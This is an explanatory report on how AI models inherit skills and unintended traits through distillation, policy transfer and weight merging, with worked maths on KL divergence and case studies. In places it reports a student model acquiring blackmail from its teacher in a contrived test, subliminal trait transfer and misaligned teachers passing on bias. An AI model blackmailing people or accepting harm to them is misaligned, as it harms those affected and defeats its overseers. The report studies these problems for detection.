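# What AI models inherit from one another through distillation, policy transfer and weight merging

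## Background: how one AI model is built from another

Developers often build a new AI model from older ones. They may train it on text that an existing model wrote, train it to choose the actions that an existing agent would choose, or compute its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) directly from those of several models. Each method can transfer skills for much less than it cost to develop them originally, but it can also transfer unintended traits, such as a political slant, a recurring mistake or a tendency to behave badly in certain situations. Developers therefore have to check the new model for unintended traits as well as for the skills they wanted.

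### Inside a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its *weights* are the adjustable numbers inside it. Solar Open 2, which the Korean company Upstage describes in the Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), has 250 billion of them. The model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, 196,608 of them in Solar Open 2. These scores are the *logits*, and a standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

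$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model therefore produces a full table of probabilities for each token, and the user never sees most of it. A developer who wants to copy a model can copy the text it generates or, with enough access, the whole table for each token.

Training adjusts the weights so that the probabilities move towards some target. A long first stage on trillions of tokens, called pretraining, produces the *base model*. *Fine-tuning* then turns the base model into an assistant or a coding model through shorter training on selected material. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Another form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, has the model produce its own attempts and gives each one a score.

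*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune a model by freezing its original weights and learning a small correction to them. A weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices whose shared dimension is the rank. If $W$ is square with 4,096 rows and the rank is 64, $B$ and $A$ together have about 3% as many numbers as $W$. *GLiDE* (2026), a report on a model for making quick decisions, used rank-64 LoRA on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to make a reasoning teacher, then trained the later stages without LoRA.

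A model that acts, such as a robot or a software agent, is usefully described by its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it observes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A language model also has a policy, with tokens as its actions. A *rollout* is one complete response or sequence of actions.

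### Outputs, actions and weights

*Distillation* trains a *student* model to reproduce the outputs of a *teacher*. In *What Is AI Model Distillation?*, Wright (2026) gives the example of a teacher that assigns a picture an 85% chance of being a motorcycle and a 12% chance of being an e-bike. These probabilities preserve the resemblance between the two, which the label "motorcycle" alone would lose. The student may also learn from finished text alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, DeepSeek-V3 had much of the mathematical, coding and document-analysis ability of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 after fine-tuning that reportedly cost about $10,000, excluding pretraining. Only outputs pass between the models, so a developer who trains on the teacher's text can at least read the training data.

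In *policy transfer*, a student model learns to copy a teacher's actions. Driverless taxis are the familiar example. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large teacher models that generate sequences of driving actions but are too big to run in a vehicle in real time. The company distils them into smaller students for the onboard computer, and a separate validation layer checks the driving model's proposed paths. Waymo still listed teacher-student models among its methods in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Policy transfer overlaps with distillation, and the distinction depends on what the student copies. When a student copies driving, each action changes what the car meets next, a problem that does not arise when it copies an essay.

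In *weight merging*, the developer combines two or more *parent models* by doing arithmetic on their weights, without needing their outputs. The simplest version averages the weights number by number. Cohere merged specialist models to make its language model Command A, according to *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026). The calculation takes minutes on an ordinary processor, according to *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), although choosing among the candidate merges still requires testing on graphics chips. The parents normally have to share an architecture, and usually a base model. Because merging uses only weights, there is no transfer dataset to inspect or filter.

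### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A *capability* is something a model can do, while a *trait* is a stable tendency in what it does when it has several options. European regulators make much the same distinction, using the term *propensities* for traits. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to consider propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as well as capabilities. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, lists several more, including discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and misalignment with human intent.

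Those three entries correspond fairly well to the kinds of unwanted inheritance that come up in research on distillation:

- A *bias* is a systematic lean in one direction. *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* studies the censorship found in some Chinese models as a trait that students might take from their teachers.
- A *fault* is a recurring error. Some Gemini models doubt that the year is really 2026, even when the user has asked for a summary of a document from that year. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash acquired this confusion when its developers trained it on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and did not acquire it from other models' answers to the same prompts.
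- A *goal* is an outcome that the model works towards. The candidate in the same study is blackmail, which the student also took over from its teacher, in a highly contrived test that offers the model an opportunity for it.

Capabilities and traits are easy to confuse in testing. Olmo 3, the comparison model in that study, did not blackmail anyone, but Google DeepMind thinks this is probably because it was not capable enough. A student that later gains the missing skill might show a tendency that earlier tests did not reveal. A model can also have capabilities that it does not fully use. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. It estimates each model's relevant abilities from subtasks and reports that most models do not fully use them.

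### When a tendency deserves to be called a goal

Google DeepMind interprets Gemini's blackmail as a product of its propensity to roleplay, which is a more modest claim than saying the model has inherited a goal. A model with a goal should find another way to get the same result when the usual way is blocked, whereas a roleplaying habit appears only in the situations that trigger it.

Psychologists have had to make this distinction in animals that cannot report their intentions. The review *Hierarchical Action Control* gives the usual criterion, which is that an action is goal-directed if it responds to changes both in what it causes and in how much that consequence is worth. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers trained mice to press a lever for a flavoured drink, then let them fill up on that flavour before a test in which pressing earned nothing. Mice with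 limited training pressed less than they did after filling up on a different flavour, which suggests that the drink's value had been guiding them. Continued pressing would have been only weak evidence of habit, because a goal-directed action can look like a habit if the experimenter fails to reduce the reward's value enough, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation*.

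Arghal and colleagues ran comparable tests on a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which had to reach a goal square on a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through in every trial. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the key in only 17% of trials, so whether it fetched the key depended mostly on whether the key was useful. Yet 75% of its wrong moves were towards the useless key. One agent can evidently show both a goal (reaching the square) and something closer to a habit (collecting keys).

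The team also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations and used them to decode a rough map of the grid and some of the upcoming steps. Such evidence is useful because behaviour alone is ambiguous. A model that fails repeatedly may be unable to do the task, and a model with a bad goal may behave well as long as doing so serves that goal.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that measuring it only indicates how well some formal model fits the system. That may be correct, but it matters less in practice than it seems to, because a developer mainly needs to know which description predicts what the student will do in new situations. Describing the student as having a goal leads to riskier predictions than describing it as having a habit.

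A tendency could reasonably be called a goal if it persists across settings, switches to new means when the developer blocks the old ones, and fades when the action stops producing the result or the result stops mattering. The tester would also have to rule out lack of ability as the explanation for any failure. Calling the goal *inherited* also requires a comparison with a student that had the same training except for a different teacher. The blackmail finding holds up in that comparison. The other criteria have not yet been tested, because the study varied the teacher and the training prompts but not what the blackmail would achieve, so the evidence supports little more than calling the tendency "goal-like".

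### How a trait gets into the student

The most obvious way for a student model to inherit a trait is to copy it from the training data. Date confusion seems to be passed on at least partly this way. Of 10,000 training prompts, 734 drew an answer that mentioned a date, and using Gemini's answers for only those 734 prompts was enough to produce the confusion.

A student can also generalise from mild examples of a trait. Even after the obvious examples are removed, some answers may still show the trait too weakly for a person or an automatic filter to flag, and training may amplify it into the obvious form. Something like this could explain why the confusion hardly declined when Google DeepMind dropped those 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest. The team could not tell whether mild examples were responsible or whether the student had inferred a whole character from the remaining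 answers.

More strangely, a student can pick up a trait from data whose meaning is unrelated to it, which researchers call *subliminal learning*. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known example, in which a teacher that favours owls writes sequences of numbers and a student trained on them comes to prefer owls. In the version that Nature Asia reports, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, against 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Google DeepMind doubts that its Gemini results are subliminal learning, because its teacher and student started from different initial weights and the team describes the effect as depending on a shared starting point.

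A developer who finds an unexplained trait in a model needs to know which of these happened. Reading the data can catch an obvious trait, and a more sensitive filter might catch a faint one, but neither is likely to find a trait in a list of numbers.

### How common the practice is

Developers that publish their methods now routinely build models from other models. The most straightforward use is to make small models cheaply. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six lightweight models that learned from two large ones, first by imitating the large models' written outputs and then by matching their logits on text the small models wrote themselves, a procedure called *on-policy distillation*. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a later family that also handles images, says that distillation from strong models to weaker ones greatly reduced the cost and effort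 of building the family's small models.

By 2026 many developers were also using distillation to combine models. They trained separate specialists in, say, mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one model, because running several side by side multiplies memory use and delay, as *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than ten teachers for a single student, and Upstage used twelve for Solar Open 2. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for agentic work and one for alignment. Beam's developers chose the alignment teacher partly to pass on its alignment with user preferences, so developers sometimes transfer traits on purpose. *DOPD* (2026) likewise cites work in which teachers transferred preferences and broader patterns of behaviour along with their answers.

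Developers disagree about whether merging weights works as well as distillation. DeepSeek says that distillation avoids the loss of performance often seen with merging. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* found that merging recovered 99.0% of the teachers' gains in a model with 8 billion parameters but only 87.3% in one with 1.7 billion, so the result may depend on model size. Some teams use both methods. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) starts its student as a merge of six specialists and then distils from them, recovering 97.0% of their average gain, compared with 79.8% for the strongest earlier method.

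New models also learn from their predecessors. The last training stage in *GLM-5* (2026) uses the model's own earlier checkpoints (saved copies of its weights) as teachers, to restore skills that later training had weakened. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage". Solar Open 2 copied 2.3% of its weights from Solar Open 1. In a test on a slightly smaller version, reusing weights this way cut the training text needed to reach a given accuracy by 42%. Solar Open 2's main pretraining mixture was 60% synthetic text.

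The teacher may come from another company. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and from DeepSeek R1. What a student learns at this stage can last through later training, at least in Google's models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) found that versions of Gemini with only pretraining and SFT scored much like the finished models on safety-related tests, though the team does not extend the claim to other model families.

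Olmo's ancestry is public, but not every model's is. Wright recounts accusations by OpenAI that DeepSeek distilled the model behind ChatGPT, and by Anthropic that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba distilled Claude. If the accusations are true, some widely used models have teachers that are not named in their documentation.

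## Distillation: training a student on a teacher's outputs

To distil a model, a developer first chooses a teacher, a student, a set of prompts and a training signal, which is the information about the teacher's outputs used to update the student's weights. The remaining work is generating text, updating the student and testing it. The initial choices affect which of the teacher's tendencies can reach the student and which of them a person checking the data could notice.

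### Choosing the teacher, the student and the prompts

The strongest available model can be a bad teacher. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used on-policy distillation to combine specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering into one student with 30 billion parameters. Each specialist had started as a copy of the student and then been trained with reinforcement learning in its own field. When the team replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger and more capable Qwen3 model, the student scored 52% instead of 65% on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. This was lower than the 54% it had scored before any distillation. With another version of the training signal, its score fell below 1%. At the start of training, the larger model's token probabilities were about five times as far from the student's as the specialist's were, so the student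 received mostly penalties and little guidance it could use.

Developers therefore have a good reason to prefer teachers that share the student's starting point, but researchers associate a shared starting point with subliminal learning.

Comparing the two models' probabilities token by token requires a shared vocabulary, so *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) pairs each teacher with a student from the same model family. Training on text alone does not require a shared vocabulary, and it works even when the developer can reach the teacher only through a chat window.

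The student is usually a smaller model if the aim is to save money, or a model of the same size if the aim is to combine specialists. In on-policy distillation, the student must also have some ability already, because the teacher can score only what the student writes. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide that the AI company Thinking Machines published in October 2025, recommends SFT first, so that the student can produce useful answers, and then on-policy distillation to make those answers more likely.

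The prompts should resemble the student's future work, but there needn't be many. Thinking Machines trained a student on a single mathematics problem, with 256 new attempts at each of 20 training steps, and the student roughly matched the teacher's performance in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on one problem tends to make a model memorise the final answer, but this student was learning the teacher's probabilities throughout each attempt, which gave it much more to learn from the same problem.

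### Three training signals

Suppose a teacher chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the third action is harmful. A real language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.

The simplest training signal is text that the teacher has written. The student minimises the *cross-entropy*

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_T} \sum_i \log \pi_S(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

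where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, $x_i$ is the $i$-th token and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. The loss falls as the student gives more probability to the tokens that the teacher wrote. This is ordinary SFT with a model as the author. Its weakness is that each answer shows one choice and hides the alternatives. If a developer collects 100 answers from the example teacher, the harmful action is missing from all of them with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. The developer would need about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

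With access to the teacher's logits, the student can learn from the whole table of probabilities. The usual measure of the mismatch between two such tables is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which is zero when they are identical. It gives different results depending on which model comes first. *Forward KL* weights each token $v$ by the teacher's probability:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S) = \sum_v \pi_T(v) \log \frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)}$$

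In the classic version, the teacher writes the text and the student is trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position. The training signal now includes the harmful action's probability of 0.01 every time the situation comes up. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) explain in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that cross-entropy on the teacher's text is the same objective estimated from samples. With unlimited text, the two signals would lead to the same student, but with 100 answers they may not.

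The method got its name from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who worked with image and speech classifiers. The probabilities that a classifier gives to wrong answers record which things resemble each other, as with the motorcycle and the e-bike, but those close to zero have almost no effect on the loss. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divided the logits by a *temperature* $T$:

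$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 2, the example teacher's probabilities become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, which makes the harmful action about seven times as probable as before. The student trains at this higher temperature but runs at a temperature of 1 in normal use. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when it trained alone and 74 when it also learned to match a larger network's outputs at a temperature of 20. The larger network made 67 errors.

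In a further test, Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set. The student still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after the researchers adjusted one number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. It had evidently learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. A developer who leaves a subject out of the prompts therefore cannot assume that the student will learn nothing about it.

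On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes the text, and the loss compares the two models' probabilities for the tokens it wrote:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_S} \sum_i \log \frac{\pi_S(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\pi_T(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

The average of the logarithm over the student's possible choices at one position is the *reverse KL*, $\sum_v \pi_S(v) \log \frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$, which weights each token by the student's probability. A student that takes the harmful action once in a million tries will probably never take it during training, so the teacher will never score it. If the student does take it, the teacher's higher probability counts as a reward, and the update makes the action more likely.

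### Covering and concentrating

Forward KL averages over the teacher's possible outputs. It heavily penalizes the student for giving almost no probability to something the teacher sometimes produces, so the student has to keep some probability on all of those outputs. Reverse KL averages over the student's possible outputs instead. The penalty is large when the student produces something the teacher almost never would, but small when it leaves out some of the teacher's less common answers, so the student can do well by concentrating on the likely ones.

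If a student never takes the harmful action but keeps the example teacher's ten-to-one ratio between the other two actions, its forward KL is infinite and its reverse KL is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01.

The strength of the correction differs too. Write $p_a$ for the student's probability of action $a$, $q_a$ for the teacher's and $R$ for the total reverse KL. The gradient on the student's logit for that action is then

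$$\text{forward: } p_a - q_a \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } p_a\left[\log \frac{p_a}{q_a} - R\right]$$

If the student gives the harmful action a probability of one in a million, forward KL pushes the action's logit up with a strength of about 0.01, and reverse KL with about a thousandth of that. *$D^2$-OPD* (2026) describes a method that uses forward KL because its purpose is to teach tokens that the student rarely produces.

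Treating reverse KL as a safety filter would be a mistake, because forward and reverse KL both reach their minimum when the student copies the teacher exactly, including the harmful 1%. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026), which derives the reverse gradient, cautions that the weak push slows learning but does not change the optimum. Zucchet and Linderman also show that the two directions give almost the same updates when student and teacher are already close. The direction makes a real difference only if the student is too small to match the teacher or starts far from it.

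Zucchet and Linderman distilled larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion parameters. Forward KL increased the student's entropy (how widely its probabilities are spread) and reverse KL reduced it, whichever model was the teacher and whichever wrote the text. They also proved that a student trained to convergence with forward KL has higher average entropy than its teacher if it cannot match the teacher exactly. Some of the extra probability may go to tokens that the teacher would hardly ever produce, so a student trained with forward KL can develop faults that its teacher doesn't have.

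### What an inspector can see

An inspector who reads the teacher's text sees the same words that the student learns from. If the harmful action is missing from the 100 answers, the student has no example of it to copy. But its absence is weak evidence about the teacher, and the student could still acquire a trait indirectly.

Distillation on logits gives the student more information than the text contains. The student can learn the teacher's 1% probability for the harmful action from answers in which the action never appears, and an inspector who reads only those answers will find nothing wrong. If the logits are saved, the inspector in the three-action example can read the 1% from one table instead of estimating it from hundreds of samples. Saved logits are harder to use on a real model, because a harmful action usually takes many tokens and each table covers only the next one. The inspector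 has to know which token would begin the harmful sequence and where in the text it would appear.

Developers often save money by keeping only the $k$ most likely tokens from each table. If $k$ is 2 in the example and the developer rescales their probabilities, the teacher appears to choose between two actions with probabilities 0.91 and 0.09, and the harmful action is missing from the data that both the student and the inspector receive. If the developer instead puts the remainder into a single "other" entry, the data show that 1% of the probability is missing, but not which actions it belonged to. The result also depends on whether the teacher's or the student's ranking decides which tokens to keep. The method in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) keeps the 16 tokens that the student ranks as most likely, which could easily leave out an action to which only the teacher gives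 a high probability.

In on-policy distillation, the training text contains none of the teacher's writing, so anyone inspecting it also needs the teacher's scores. Each score reflects how likely the teacher would be to write that token at that point, whether or not the token is correct or harmless. Thinking Machines describes a student that treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. A useful audit would record both models' probabilities and look for tokens to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the student does.

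### Generating, training and evaluating

When the teacher writes the text, the developer can generate it once, check it and reuse it for several students. On-policy distillation has to generate new text throughout training:

1. The student answers a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability it gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher processes each answer in a single pass, without writing anything, and returns its own probability for the same tokens.
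3. The software subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's and uses the difference as that token's reward.
4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning update changes the student's weights, and the updated student answers the next batch.

The main argument for on-policy distillation is that it lets the student learn from its own mistakes. A student trained only on the teacher's text gets no practice in recovering from errors that the teacher never makes, and one early error can lead it further and further from the kind of text it was trained on. Thinking Machines compares learning from a teacher's text to watching a chess grandmaster, who rarely gets into a beginner's positions. On-policy distillation is more like having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves. On-policy distillation also provides a reward for every token, while reinforcement learning typically provides one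 for the whole answer.

On-policy distillation can take much less computation than reinforcement learning or SFT. According to figures that Thinking Machines quotes from the Qwen team, reinforcement learning brought one model to 67.6% on the 2024 AIME in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation brought it to 74.4% in 1,800. In Thinking Machines' own experiment, on-policy distillation raised a student from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. The company estimates that further SFT would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation for the same gain, depending on whether the developer already has the teacher's text.

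But these comparisons change several things at once. Piskorz and colleagues changed one at a time while distilling 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. The best average accuracy was 72% when the student generated the training text and 73% when the teacher did. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% in every setting with forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. Training on the student's own text improved results on harder versions of the arithmetic task. Combined with reverse KL, it also reduced how much of the teacher's style the student incidentally picked up. However, Askin and colleagues found that misalignment can also pass through on-policy distillation.

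A developer who already has good text from the teacher and a single narrow task may gain little by switching to on-policy distillation. Switching is more likely to help when the student has to do long tasks in which errors build up, or when no suitable text exists.

Thinking Machines also tested an earlier version of the student as its teacher, the arrangement used for GLM-5. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data, which lowered the model's score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the original Qwen3-8B brought the score back up to 83%, and the model's knowledge of the documents also improved slightly. The same procedure could presumably bring back a fault that the fine-tuning had removed.

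Evaluation should compare the student with the teacher and also with the student as it was before training. Ma and colleagues express the result as a fraction,

$$\frac{s - s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{teacher}} - s_{\text{before}}}$$

where $s$ is the trained student's score. A value of 0 means that the student gained nothing, and 1 means that it caught up with the teacher. Nothing prevents a developer from computing the same fraction for a trait, such as how often each model gives a biased answer. The tests should also cover abilities that the training was not supposed to change. Piskorz and colleagues tested their students on seven unrelated benchmarks. At the lower of two learning rates the average moved by at most 1.3 points, and at the higher one it dropped by 11 to 14, even though students trained with forward KL did about equally well on the target task at either rate.

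### Recipes with several specialist teachers

The most detailed public recipes of 2026 combine several specialist models by on-policy distillation. Xiaomi described the approach in January in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). The developer fine-tunes a general model, trains separate copies of it with reinforcement learning in different fields, and then trains one student on its own answers, each scored by the specialist in that field. In the three-field comparison by Ma and colleagues, some of whom work at Xiaomi, this recovered 94% of the specialists' gains on average, compared with 88% for reinforcement learning on all the fields together and 82% for SFT on the specialists' answers. Separate teams can also develop the specialists in parallel, and a failed run affects only one specialist.

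*DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar stage that entirely replaced the earlier practice of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. Its loss is a weighted sum of the reverse KL to each specialist:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

Here $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th specialist and $w_i$ its weight. DeepSeek computes this over the full vocabulary. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that scoring only the token the student wrote is correct on average, but DeepSeek considers it too noisy and says it makes training unstable. Storing logits for more than 100,000 tokens at every position would take too much space, so the company saves each teacher's last-layer activations and recomputes the logits from them. An auditor could in principle use these activations to recover the teacher's low-probability options.

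Motif's developers, by contrast, trained their student with seven specialist teachers and only one teacher probability per token, although their software can use full tables of teacher probabilities, according to *Motif 3* (2026). They also switched off the rewards for solving the tasks. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes a student that likewise learns only from the reverse KL to its teachers. This kind of loss gives the student as much credit for imitating a teacher's faults as for its skills, so developers have to deal with the faults in the teacher beforehand or in the student afterwards.

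*Micius-Flash* (2026) shows that on-policy training can use forward KL instead of reverse KL. The student writes the text, and the loss is computed over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, plus one entry for the remaining probability.

| Model | Specialist teachers | What the student receives at each token |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | More than 10 | The teacher's full table, through reverse KL |
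| Solar Open 2 | 12 | The teacher's full table, through reverse KL |
| Beam | 2 | The teacher's full table, through reverse KL |
| *Motif 3* | 7 | The teacher's probability for the token the student wrote |
| *Micius-Flash* | 4 | The teacher's 32 likeliest tokens and a total for the rest, through forward KL |

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) gives the fullest account of how much each teacher contributes. The larger model, Super, had six specialist teachers, and its student also received only the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote. In the first stage, 35% of the prompts went to a specialist in agentic work, 25% to one in reasoning, 20% to one in alignment and 15% to one in using tools on images. The other 5% went to a frozen copy of the student, which discourages the student from drifting in areas that no specialist covers. NVIDIA split the training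 into two stages because some skills peaked within a few steps and then declined. In the second stage, which concentrated on chat and vision, the alignment teacher's share rose to 30%.

That alignment teacher is a likely source of the finished model's conversational traits. Its training data included material on the model's own identity, and a reward model compared the teacher's answers with fixed answers from Google's Gemma 4 31B. Gemma therefore had some influence on what counted as a good answer, even though it wrote no text for the student to copy and would not appear in a list of the student's direct teachers.

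The second stage also softened the teachers' scores by mixing one part of each teacher's probabilities with four parts of the student's own. This makes training more stable and limits the penalty for any token to about 0.22, however low the teacher's probability for it. Rewards have no comparable limit. In the three-action example, a student that had a one-in-a-million probability of taking the harmful action would receive a reward of 7.6 for taking it, compared with 9.2 without the mixing. The mixing therefore weakens a good teacher's penalties for bad actions far more than it weakens a bad teacher's rewards for them.

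## Biases, errors and habits that pass through visible outputs

Most distillation data is ordinary text, such as worked mathematics problems, summaries, code and advice. Training on it can pass on a teacher's traits and weaken safeguards the student already had.

A student's biases can't be predicted from its teacher's alone. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B and Mixtral answer 52,000 everyday prompts, then fine-tuned three models on each set of answers. Overall stereotyping scores changed by up to 36%, although the prompts weren't chosen to bring out stereotypes. Llama 2 13B's score for disability bias rose by 80% after it learned from Llama 2 7B. Yet some students became less biased after learning from a teacher that was more biased than they were.

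### Opinions, stereotypes and attitudes to harm

Political opinions can pass through answers that have nothing to do with politics. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B to side with one group or the other. These teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, which covered common-sense reasoning, general knowledge and school mathematics. Small students from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families trained on the answers and then took the opinion survey. The team scored each student by

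$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which it gave the first and the second group's majority answer. Whichever benchmark or student family the team looked at, students of a teacher that favoured the first group scored higher than students of its opposite. The same happened with groups that differed in religion or education. Transfer was strongest for religion, and weakest into the Qwen student.

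In that experiment the students copied whatever the teachers answered, so the two sets of training data may have differed in their mistakes. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, removed this difference by keeping only the questions that every teacher answered correctly, from a pool of 16,364 in science and mathematics. They trained one teacher, a version of Qwen3-32B, to accept a risk of harm to people when avoiding it would mean giving up a business objective, and trained a second version to avoid the harm. In a test built on such dilemmas, the first teacher avoided harm in 25% of cases and the second in 56%. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided it in 31% of cases after learning from the first teacher and 59% after learning from the second. For Granite 4.1 8B, an IBM model from a different family, the figures were 28% and 52%.

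The difference between the students remained after another model had paraphrased all the training answers. A weaker difference also appeared in on-policy distillation, where the teacher writes no text. However, when Tang and Yen built the same two kinds of teacher from a Mistral model, the Granite students hardly differed. The students' willingness to carry out harmful requests also did not consistently follow their teacher's attitude. The teachers were specially trained to differ, so these results show that an attitude can pass through correct answers, but not how often this happens with teachers that developers use in practice.

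Whether distillation amplifies a bias depends partly on whether the student is compared with its teacher or with itself before training. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that students tended to rely more than their teachers on spurious correlations, which are shortcuts that work in the training data and fail elsewhere. Choosing a larger teacher did not reliably help. Distillation can still leave a student less biased than it was before training. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), text from an ordinary teacher consistently reduced stereotyping. The effect reversed when the researchers used a misaligned teacher with a prompt that called for bias. Creative writing from that teacher raised the study's bias score by about 22, even though the text contained no explicit bias, and the effect was much stronger when teacher and student came from the same model family.

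A third comparison is between a model and its training data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on collections of opinions in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. On the questions that the data covered, the models gave the larger group's opinion more often than it appeared in the data. Having the models reason before answering reduced the effect. However, this experiment trained models directly on opinions, and the team's distillation experiment compared students only with one another, so it cannot show whether a student became more partisan than its teacher.

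A model can also strengthen its own bias. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, had Llama 3.1 8B write biographies, mostly from deliberately biased prompts, and then fine-tuned it on a mixture of these and real ones. At every synthetic share tested, from 5% to 50%, the model became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both, with a larger increase for men. In a larger version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini raised its recommended salaries for women and lowered them for men. The team suggests that earlier fairness training had made GPT-4o-mini sensitive to gender bias, and that the new data reinforced this. If so, the same data can push two models in opposite directions, depending on what each had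 learned before.

### Errors and style

Copying a teacher can remove some of its errors. Suppose a teacher's numerical answer to question $x$ is

$$t(x) = f(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $f(x)$ is the correct answer, $b(x)$ is a systematic error and $\varepsilon$ is a random error that averages zero. A sufficiently flexible student that minimises the squared difference from many such answers will learn $f(x) + b(x)$. The random errors cancel out and the systematic ones stay. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) makes this point about imitation in general, and adds that a student can outperform one trained on the original data because the teacher has already smoothed out some of its noise. An occasional slip in arithmetic may therefore do little harm, while a fixed belief about the date, like the one Gemini 3 Flash acquired, is just the sort of error that more data will not average away.

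Students pick up a teacher's style very easily. In experiments by Shimabucoro and colleagues, the average length of an answer more than doubled in some students, while the complexity and variety of their vocabulary changed much less. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared reasoning models with students trained on their written reasoning. The students copied their teachers' long-winded style but not their ability to tell when a problem needs it, so they used elaborate methods on problems that simpler ones would have solved.

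### Judges that favour related students

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. If the judge also wrote the student's training data, it may reward the student for sounding familiar. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on 30,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3. They then had the three teachers judge the students' answers in head-to-head comparisons. For two teachers $i$ and $j$, they measured favouritism as

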